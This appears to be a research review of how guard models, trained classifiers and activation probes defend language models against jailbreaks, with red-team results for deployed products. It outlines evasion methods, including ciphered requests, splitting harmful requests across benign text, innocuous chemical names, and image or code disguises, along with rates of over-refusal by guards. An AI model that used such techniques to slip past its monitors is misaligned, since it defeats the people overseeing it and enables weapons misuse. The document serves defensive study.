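The two weaker guards failed in opposite ways. GPT-4o mini missed most of the successful attacks and still blocked about one harmless request in eight. Haiku stopped nearly every attack, but only because it blocked nearly everything in code. Huang and colleagues had predicted such failures for guards less capable than the target.

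They had also expected a guard equal to the target to give real protection. The Sonnet guard was much better at letting harmless requests through, but it cut attack success by only 10 percentage points, compared with 9 for GPT-4o mini, a difference too small to mean anything. It also tripled the computation, because each request needed three calls to Sonnet instead of one.

Allowing six attempts per request makes the guards look weaker than allowing one would, but real attackers can retry too. The experiment doesn't show whether the Sonnet guard failed to decode the messages or decoded them but didn't recognise the harm. The target could evidently read the codes, but a guard that only gives a verdict may not work through the text as carefully as a model that has to answer it.

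Haiku's result may be less of a failure than it seems, because few people send harmless requests in invented codes. If, hypothetically, one conversation in 10,000 contained such a request, blocking them all would raise the refusal rate by only 0.01 percentage points. How often the guard blocks ordinary English matters much more, and this test didn't measure that.

### Guards trained for one job

Anthropic later deliberately trained guards to block coded conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a constitution, a written list of the kinds of content to allow and block. A model trained only to be helpful wrote example requests and answers for each category. The researchers then translated, reworded and disguised the examples, using known jailbreaks and combinations of them, so the guards would be trained on the same content in many forms.

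One guard reads the user's input, and another reads the target model's answer as the model writes it and can stop it at any token. The input guard also learned to block any attempt to set up a coded conversation, whatever the coded message said.

In the first version, the guards were built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and protected the same model. About 183 people actively attacked it for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, with rewards of up to $15,000. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports answered all ten in even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. But this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so some of its strength came from blocking far too much.

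The second version used smaller guards, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, to protect an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet from questions about chemical weapons. The guarded system blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Sonnet alone. These attempts used techniques and disguises that the researchers had left out of the guards' training. The guards raised the refusal rate for ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

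Sharma and colleagues also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a guard without training it for the task, much as Huang and colleagues had. They tried a simple instruction, an instruction to reason first, and a prompt with 32 examples. All three versions blocked fewer jailbreaks, caused more unnecessary refusals and cost more than the trained guards, which used the smaller Haiku model.

But the trained guards had an easier task than the guards Huang and colleagues tested. They had to cover one kind of weapon instead of everything in HarmBench, and they could block messages in a code they had been trained on without understanding them. Their success shows that a small guard may not need to understand coded requests, but it doesn't show that a small guard can understand them.

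### Reading the answer

A guard that understands the request poorly can still catch the attack by reading the answer, unless the attacker gets the target to disguise the answer too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) found that attackers had beaten the earlier design in two ways. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through harmless text for the target to put together. Others had the target use innocent names for sensitive chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless to a guard that hadn't seen the prompt.

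The second method also shows the limit of blocking whatever a guard can't interpret, which works only if the guard can detect that it has failed to interpret the text. A recipe that calls a chemical a food flavouring can get past this defence because it looks like an ordinary recipe, whereas text in an unfamiliar cipher looks strange.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two guards with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. They built it from Claude 3.5 Haiku and used it to protect Claude Opus 4, a far more capable model. Paid attackers looked for serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They found two in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design.

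Only one attack on the new guard got answers to all eight questions, and it took 100 hours to find. Four attacks had done so against the older design, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. With so few successful attacks, the difference could be due to chance. The older design was weak largely because of the text its guards were given, and a more capable guard given only the answer would probably have had the same problem.

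### Using the target's own signals

Reading both sides of the conversation with a Haiku-sized guard cost 50% more than the older design. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost by using a cheap guard for all traffic and sending only suspicious conversations to a better one. The average cost is:

cost per conversation = cost of the first guard + share sent on × cost of the second guard

If the second guard uses 1 unit of compute, the first used about a third of a unit and passed about 10% of traffic to the second, for an average of 0.43 units. The researchers then replaced the first guard with a probe that reads the target's activations. The target computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. It passed on about 5.5% of traffic, lowering the average to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the previous average.

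| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One guard reading both | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap guard, then a better one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a guard | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a probe and a guard built from Claude Haiku 4.5. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness, and no attack got the model to answer all eight questions. At the older design's rate, they would have found about four serious weaknesses, so the result is encouraging but could be due to chance. The tests also used different target models, and some used different questions and rewards. If the older design added about as much cost as the system Sharma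 and colleagues measured, the final one adds less than 1% to the cost of running the target.

Zhu and colleagues report that later attacks have got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers with little loss of the target model's ability.

Probes change what parity requires because they have almost no ability of their own. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of numbers the target has already computed. If the target decodes a message to answer it, those numbers may contain the decoded meaning, which the probe can use even though it can't decode the message itself.

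On about 7,000 recorded conversations from human attackers, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of the attacks, slightly more than a guard built from Haiku 4.5 did. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, and their verdicts were less similar than those of two separate guards.

A probe can still miss harm that the target doesn't represent clearly. Chua and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppressed the harm signal in the prompt, but the signal was present while the model answered. This is a reason to keep the probe running while the target generates its answer, as this one does.

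Probes also depend on their training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how Google's researchers used them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes were useful and needed little compute, but those trained on short prompts failed on much longer ones. Training directly on long prompts took more than ten times as much compute for similar results. A probe can therefore share all of the target's abilities and still have mismatched generalization of its own.

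### What greater ability adds

General ability still helps a guard. Sharma and colleagues trained guards from five sizes of one model on the same amount of data, and the larger guards caught more jailbreaks at the same false-alarm rate. They also seemed to generalize better to disguised inputs that their training hadn't covered. Training on more kinds of disguise generally helped too.

The Haiku guards wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, but 26% of the harder ones in GPQA. Larger guards generally blocked fewer of these questions at the same level of robustness. A guard that doesn't understand the chemistry may be unable to tell a legitimate question from a dangerous one.

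Making a model a better assistant doesn't necessarily make it a better guard. Sharma and colleagues got their best guards from a version of Haiku that had only been pretrained. Guards built from the version trained to be helpful, honest and harmless did worse, probably because that training had already shaped what the model treated as harmful.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 guards, including specialised products and general-purpose models given only a prompt. On undisguised harmful requests, the best guards of each kind did about equally well. Qwen3Guard, a specialised guard with 8 billion parameters, caught 94.9% with no false alarms, and the general-purpose gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% with false alarms on 0.3% of harmless requests. The specialised guards were typically about five times as fast.

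Disguised requests were harder for the specialised guards. They typically flagged about half of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while general-purpose models flagged 14%. One product caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. The specialised guards seem to have reacted more to the disguise than to the request inside it. The general-purpose models were slower, and the leading commercial ones cost 10 to 100 times as much.

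Among the general-purpose models, newer or larger versions mostly gave fewer false alarms without catching more jailbreaks.

| Guard | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 74.4% | 29.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 68.3% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 gave far fewer false alarms than Sonnet 4.5 and missed no more jailbreaks, so it was probably better at distinguishing jailbreaks from harmless requests. GPT-5.4 flagged fewer jailbreaks and fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.2, which could just mean that its threshold for flagging was higher. The gpt-oss models were an exception to the pattern, as gpt-oss-120b caught 88.2% of jailbreaks and gpt-oss-20b only 67.3%, though the larger model gave more false alarms.

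The three guards Huang and colleagues tested fit the general pattern, because the most capable one stood out for its lack of false alarms. Even the best guards had gaps. Half of those Waibl and colleagues tested caught less than 12% of requests drawn as pictures made of text characters.

Mariaccia and colleagues concluded from an earlier version of this benchmark that good misuse detection depends on general ability. Some of the specialised products they tested caught almost no misuse written in encodings such as Base64. Anthropic's guards share features with both general models and specialised products, because they are general language models with extra training on many disguises. *DecipherGuard* (2025) also supports training guards to handle jailbreaks. Its guard blocked 94% of harmful prompts disguised in ten ways, 36% to 65% more than existing guards.

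### Equal access to the input

Even a capable guard model fails if it can't read the harmful request. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Blind, Not Weak* with models that read both text and images. Four of their five guards read only text and blocked none of the harmful requests sent as images. When the target model first transcribed the image for the guard, block rates rose to between 67% and 90%. In a matched test, transcription raised block rates by 69 to 84 percentage points for the text-only guards, but by only 17 points for the fifth guard, which could already read images.

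This improvement did not require making the guards more capable, but it came with more false alarms. Transcription made Llama Guard 3 block 9 percentage points more of the harmless requests, and another guard, WildGuard, block 69 points more. The researchers had chosen harmless requests that were easy to mistake for harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer false alarms than these tests produced.

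The guards also missed harmful requests in text they could read. They blocked about 97% of harmful requests in plain text, but only 43% when the same requests were hidden in computer code. Llama Guard 3 blocked them equally well in code, but it also wrongly flagged 61% of harmless requests in code, up from 10% in plain text. Zhang and colleagues tested many combinations of guard and target against an attacker who could choose from 11 disguises. No combination reduced attack success to 40% or less while refusing fewer than 70% of the harmless requests. They tested only two small targets, so better guards or targets might achieve this.

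### Which parity requirement survives

Equal general ability is the least well supported form of the parity requirement. Haiku-based guards strongly protected more capable models, so a guard doesn't need to match the model it guards, at least for a narrow range of harms. Matching it isn't enough either, since the copy of Sonnet let most coded attacks through. A guard's ability matters most where it has to judge difficult content without blocking legitimate users.

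A guard doesn't have to understand every input that the target can use, as long as it rejects the ones it can't understand or gets help from the target through a transcript, an answer or a probe. Rejection works best for inputs that look unusual and that few legitimate users need. It would be a poor policy for a less common language because it would shut out the people who speak it.

The evidence is strongest for training guards on the harms they must catch, the forms those harms can take, and harmless examples that look similar. When Sharma and colleagues left out their specially written harmless examples, the guards' robustness fell by more than 40%. A developer whose model learns to follow a new kind of code therefore may not need a guard as capable as the model, but needs to test the existing guard on that code and retrain it if it fails.

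## Evidence from deployed systems

A commercial chat product combines a model, its safety training, one or more guard models and usually some account monitoring for misuse. Tests of finished products therefore measure protection in practice, but they seldom show which part stopped an attack. Outsiders also can't change one part while holding the others fixed.

### The cost of breaking a product

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, compared four leading products by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each one (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It defined a universal jailbreak as one that gets harmful answers to at least 75% of the requests in a field such as chemical weapons. An attacker can reuse such a jailbreak instead of starting again with every question.

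The researchers collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester built 500 more by hand. The 360 harmful requests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. In the table, an attack counts as universal if it reached 75% in at least one field.

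| Product | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure is a lower bound that depends on the size of the test. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the success rate for such attacks is below about three in 1,000, with 95% confidence. The true cost could be far higher, or no attack of this kind may work at all. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may still have given some harmful answers, because an attack that succeeded on 70% of requests would not count as universal.

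Scoring errors probably made the jailbreak counts for Grok and Gemini too low. Compared with human labels on 600 replies, the automated evaluators missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failed attempts. The evaluators did not check whether the answers were accurate.

The cost estimate is roughly the price of a query, times the number of queries per attack, times the number of attacks tried before one works. A product with expensive queries can therefore look more secure than it is. Query prices probably explain little of the difference in cost between Grok and Gemini, since Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks and cost about a fifth as much to break. The formula leaves out the attacker's working time and the cost of replacing banned accounts, and it assumes that the attacker has FAR.AI's software.

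The exact prices are less reliable than the ranking, which stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber field at $24, while the technical report puts it at $206, though almost any attacker could afford either sum.

### Different protection within one product

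Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological requests on any of the four products. In the other four fields, the estimated cost of finding one was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Screening outside the model probably accounts for much of this difference. Timm and colleagues also sent the requests without a jailbreak and recorded how often the company's system rejected them before the model generated anything. The table averages their results over two sets of requests of equal size.

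| Field | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

Google's system rejected nearly all the biological requests and almost none of the others, which matches where Gemini resisted jailbreaks and where it didn't. The match is weaker for Grok and GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok was easiest to jailbreak on chemical weapons, although its system rejected 39% of the plain chemical requests. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted chemical attacks even though OpenAI's system rejected hardly any plain chemical requests in advance, so the model's own refusals or a check on its answers must have stopped the attacks.

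The test provides almost no evidence about Fable 5's own refusals, because none of the plain requests reached the model. It could refuse very reliably, or it could be easy to jailbreak without its guards.

The results for Grok and Gemini are better evidence about the models themselves. Timm and colleagues asked each model to label the requests as harmful or safe, and nearly every label was "harmful". They counted a blocked question as a "harmful" label, but outside biology these two products blocked few plain requests, so the models must have supplied most of the labels. Both models still answered many of the same requests when a jailbreak was added. This could be another case of a model recognising harm without refusing, though the models labelled only the plain versions and may have missed the harm in the disguised ones.

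The choice of attacks also limits what the leaderboard can show about instruction following. Some attacks encoded the request, but none combined several encodings or similar transformations, because models tended to be unable to read the resulting prompts. Stacked ciphers are among the attacks that most clearly depend on a model's skill, as the experiment on Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which they say can work better on the most robust products.

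### Successive versions of the same product

A comparison over time is only fair if both versions are tested with the same requests, attacks and scoring. FAR.AI's tests come close, because the researchers ran the same attacks on earlier models from three of the four companies. They found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, or in the newer Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the tests can't show whether the newer models improved on the earlier ones.

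An expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more of them overall on Grok 4.5. A targeted defence for biology is a likelier explanation than a general improvement in recognising harm, which should have helped in more than one field.

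DeepSeek's models provide a less complete comparison. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model refused every plain request, but three attacks that needed little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field. One of them, a public jailbreak for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on every request. The researchers estimate that an attacker needs about 15 minutes to use it.

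DeepSeek's newer model, V4-Pro, therefore still had a publicly known weakness. Struppek and colleagues give no success rate for V3.2 on the same requests, so their result doesn't show whether the weakness grew or shrank. They found that the jailbroken V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, much as Zhu and colleagues found for the strongest Claude models.

V4-Pro is also an open-weight model, so DeepSeek can improve its own service but can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

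A model's jailbreak resistance can look very different depending on which attacks a test uses. Ubicloud, a cloud computing company, scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 93.5 for resisting jailbreaks, compared with 100 for Claude Opus 4.8. Ubicloud used published prompts from PAIR and GCG, two attack methods from 2023. A model can resist those prompts and still fail against a jailbreak written for its immediate predecessor. Ubicloud's and FAR.AI's scores differ greatly even though both tested the same model.

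Protection can also improve quickly. In August 2026, the security company F5 reported that Fable 5 had entered its regular model ranking at the top for both security and capability, while Grok 4.5 had entered at the bottom (F5, 2026). In a later table, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 at its high setting ranked third with a security score of 93.31, behind Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, neither of which is Anthropic's most capable model. If F5 used similar attacks for both rankings, Grok rose from the bottom to near the top within months. The rankings alone don't show whether xAI changed the model's training, its guards or both.

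System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, usually describe safeguards in the developer's own terms and compare a model with its predecessor, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out. Such comparisons can show progress within one company but not how its models rank against those of other companies. For example, Anthropic reported a much lower hijacking rate for Mythos Preview than for Sonnet 4.6, but this result concerns embedded instructions. Mythos Preview is also a much more powerful class of model, so the drop doesn't isolate a change between generations.

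### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

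In one comparison, finding and applying a publicly known attack that got answers about biological misuse took ten minutes for a system released between 2024 and 2025. Another leading system, released six months later, required a new attack and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

The Institute doesn't name the two systems or say that one company made both, so they may not be successive versions. The comparison also relies on a single search for each system. If the public attack had failed on the first one, the experts might have needed hours for it too.

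The testers' skill also changes over time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Davies (2025) said that his team had developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress. If the testers were better by the time they attacked the second system, the 40-fold increase understates how much stronger its defences were. Davies also called attack time a rough measure.

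A comparison within one model avoids some of these problems. Davies reported that his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm, although the model's general ability was the same in both cases. He attributed the difference to companies' work on defending against a few kinds of request. Attack times for the latest models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

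Some of the gap between fields could also come from how many harmless uses each field has. The Institute notes that a field with few such uses is easier to defend, because a company can block more requests without inconveniencing many people. Biological weapons may therefore be easier to guard against than hacking, where attackers and defenders often need the same information. That part of the gap would still come from differences in how much companies can practically block, not in how capable their models are.

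The Institute has seen no strong evidence that more capable systems resist attacks better even without extra safeguards, though it had thought they might. It also warns that a more capable system may be easier to attack if its defences don't improve with it. An attacker could, for example, prompt the model in a language or encoding that a weaker safeguard can't process. Wei and colleagues described the same danger in 2023, but the Institute gives no figures for how often it has occurred in real products.

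### A public contest with AI agents

The Institute's main statistical evidence about capability comes from a contest it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules. The agents ran on 22 leading models in 44 simulated workplaces, and the attackers didn't know which model they faced. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model.

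Averaged over sessions, attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded 5.7% of the time, while embedded instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time. The rules also covered much more than harmful answers, including leaks of private data and unauthorised purchases. The overall results therefore combine jailbreaks with hijacking.

The organisers then tried 4,700 successful attacks on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the contest. With one attack per rule, the models broke between 20% and 60% of the rules. After 10 to 100 attacks, most had broken nearly all the rules. These rates are higher than an ordinary attacker could expect, because the organisers chose attacks that had already worked.

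More capable models were slightly more robust. The UK AI Security Institute reports an R² of 0.097 between models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and their resistance to the selected attacks, so capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance between models. The corresponding correlation of about 0.31 could easily arise by chance with about 20 models. The later public competition on embedded instructions found an equally weak correlation.

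Individual models fit the weak trend poorly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* notes that o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and did better on capability benchmarks, but it wasn't correspondingly harder to attack. Turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly more robust, and longer reasoning barely improved o3-mini's robustness.

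A model's developer seemed to matter more. Claude models had the lowest attack success rates in the contest, and attacks often carried over between models from the same company, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Shared safety training could explain both patterns, although such models also tend to share data and design.

The contest can't establish how instruction following affects jailbreaks, because GPQA doesn't measure instruction following. Stronger instruction following can also make a model more obedient to both the operator and the attacker, and these two effects could largely cancel out in an overall correlation.

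### Claims about Claude Fable 5

Public claims of jailbreaking a new model are harder to evaluate than tests with fixed rules because they usually involve a few chosen examples. The claims about Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, are best treated as case reports. Soon after the release, a security researcher publicly claimed to have bypassed the model's safety controls, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic replied that the demonstration hadn't bypassed the safety classifiers, which are guard models that screen Fable 5.

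Both sides in such a dispute can be right about what happened. A prompt may bypass a model's usual refusal and produce text that the classifiers allow because they don't rate it as dangerous. The model has then been jailbroken in one sense, but the product's main defence hasn't failed.

A second case had much greater consequences. On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that it had reviewed a report it believed was behind the order.

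According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

On this account, the safeguards missed something they were meant to block, but the attacker gained nothing that wasn't already available from other models. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, and it counts this case among them. Such a jailbreak would rate very low on the severity scale Anthropic proposed soon afterwards.

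That assessment comes from Anthropic, which has the most to lose. The company published neither Amazon's report nor the prompts, so readers can't check whether the same technique might have produced anything worse. Anthropic says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government lifted its restrictions on June 30.

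By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic describes no change to Fable 5 itself, so the product became more resistant to the attack while the underlying model apparently stayed the same.

Neither case involved a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said that its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private groups had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5 without finding one, though it expected someone eventually would. The Institute had broken every system it tested up to October 2025, in one case after seven hours, so this looks like progress. But the thousands of hours are a total across many people, so they can't be compared directly with the seven hours one expert needed for one attack.

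### Ability or safety effort

The most robust products are also among the most capable. Fable 5 led F5's ranking on both measures, and it and GPT-5.6 Sol were the two products that FAR.AI couldn't break. This doesn't show that capability makes a model better at refusing, because safety effort also rises with capability. A company has more reason to protect a model that could help with a serious attack, and companies that can afford to train the best models can also afford better defences. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards.

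FAR.AI attributes the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic began using its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers of protection with ChatGPT Agent that July. This timing fits FAR.AI's explanation but doesn't prove it, since both companies' models also became much more capable over the same period.

Comparisons within a single model are more informative, and they favour safety effort as the explanation for differences in resistance to jailbreaks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was easy to jailbreak in every field except the one where Google screened nearly all requests. In the Institute's tests, the time needed to jailbreak one model varied about 30-fold with the kind of harm. Ability could explain these gaps only if models were far better at recognising biological threats than other serious threats, but Timm and colleagues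 found that models labelled nearly all the requests harmful in every field.

Simple attacks still worked in mid-2026 on Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all far more capable than the models that Wei and colleagues attacked in 2023. Capability alone evidently doesn't make a model refuse reliably. It may still help developers who invest in safety, because it could improve a model's judgement or provide a better base for a guard model.

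Tests of deployed systems are better evidence about products than about the models inside them. If a filter blocks a request before it reaches the model, the test doesn't show whether the model would have complied. A new product could therefore be harder to jailbreak than the previous one even if its model is easier to jailbreak.

Anthropic could separate the model's own resistance to jailbreaks from the effect of added safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to trusted organisations. Running the same attacks on both would show how much of Fable 5's resistance comes from its extra safeguards. Repeating this with later pairs would show whether the underlying models' own resistance rises or falls as they become more capable.
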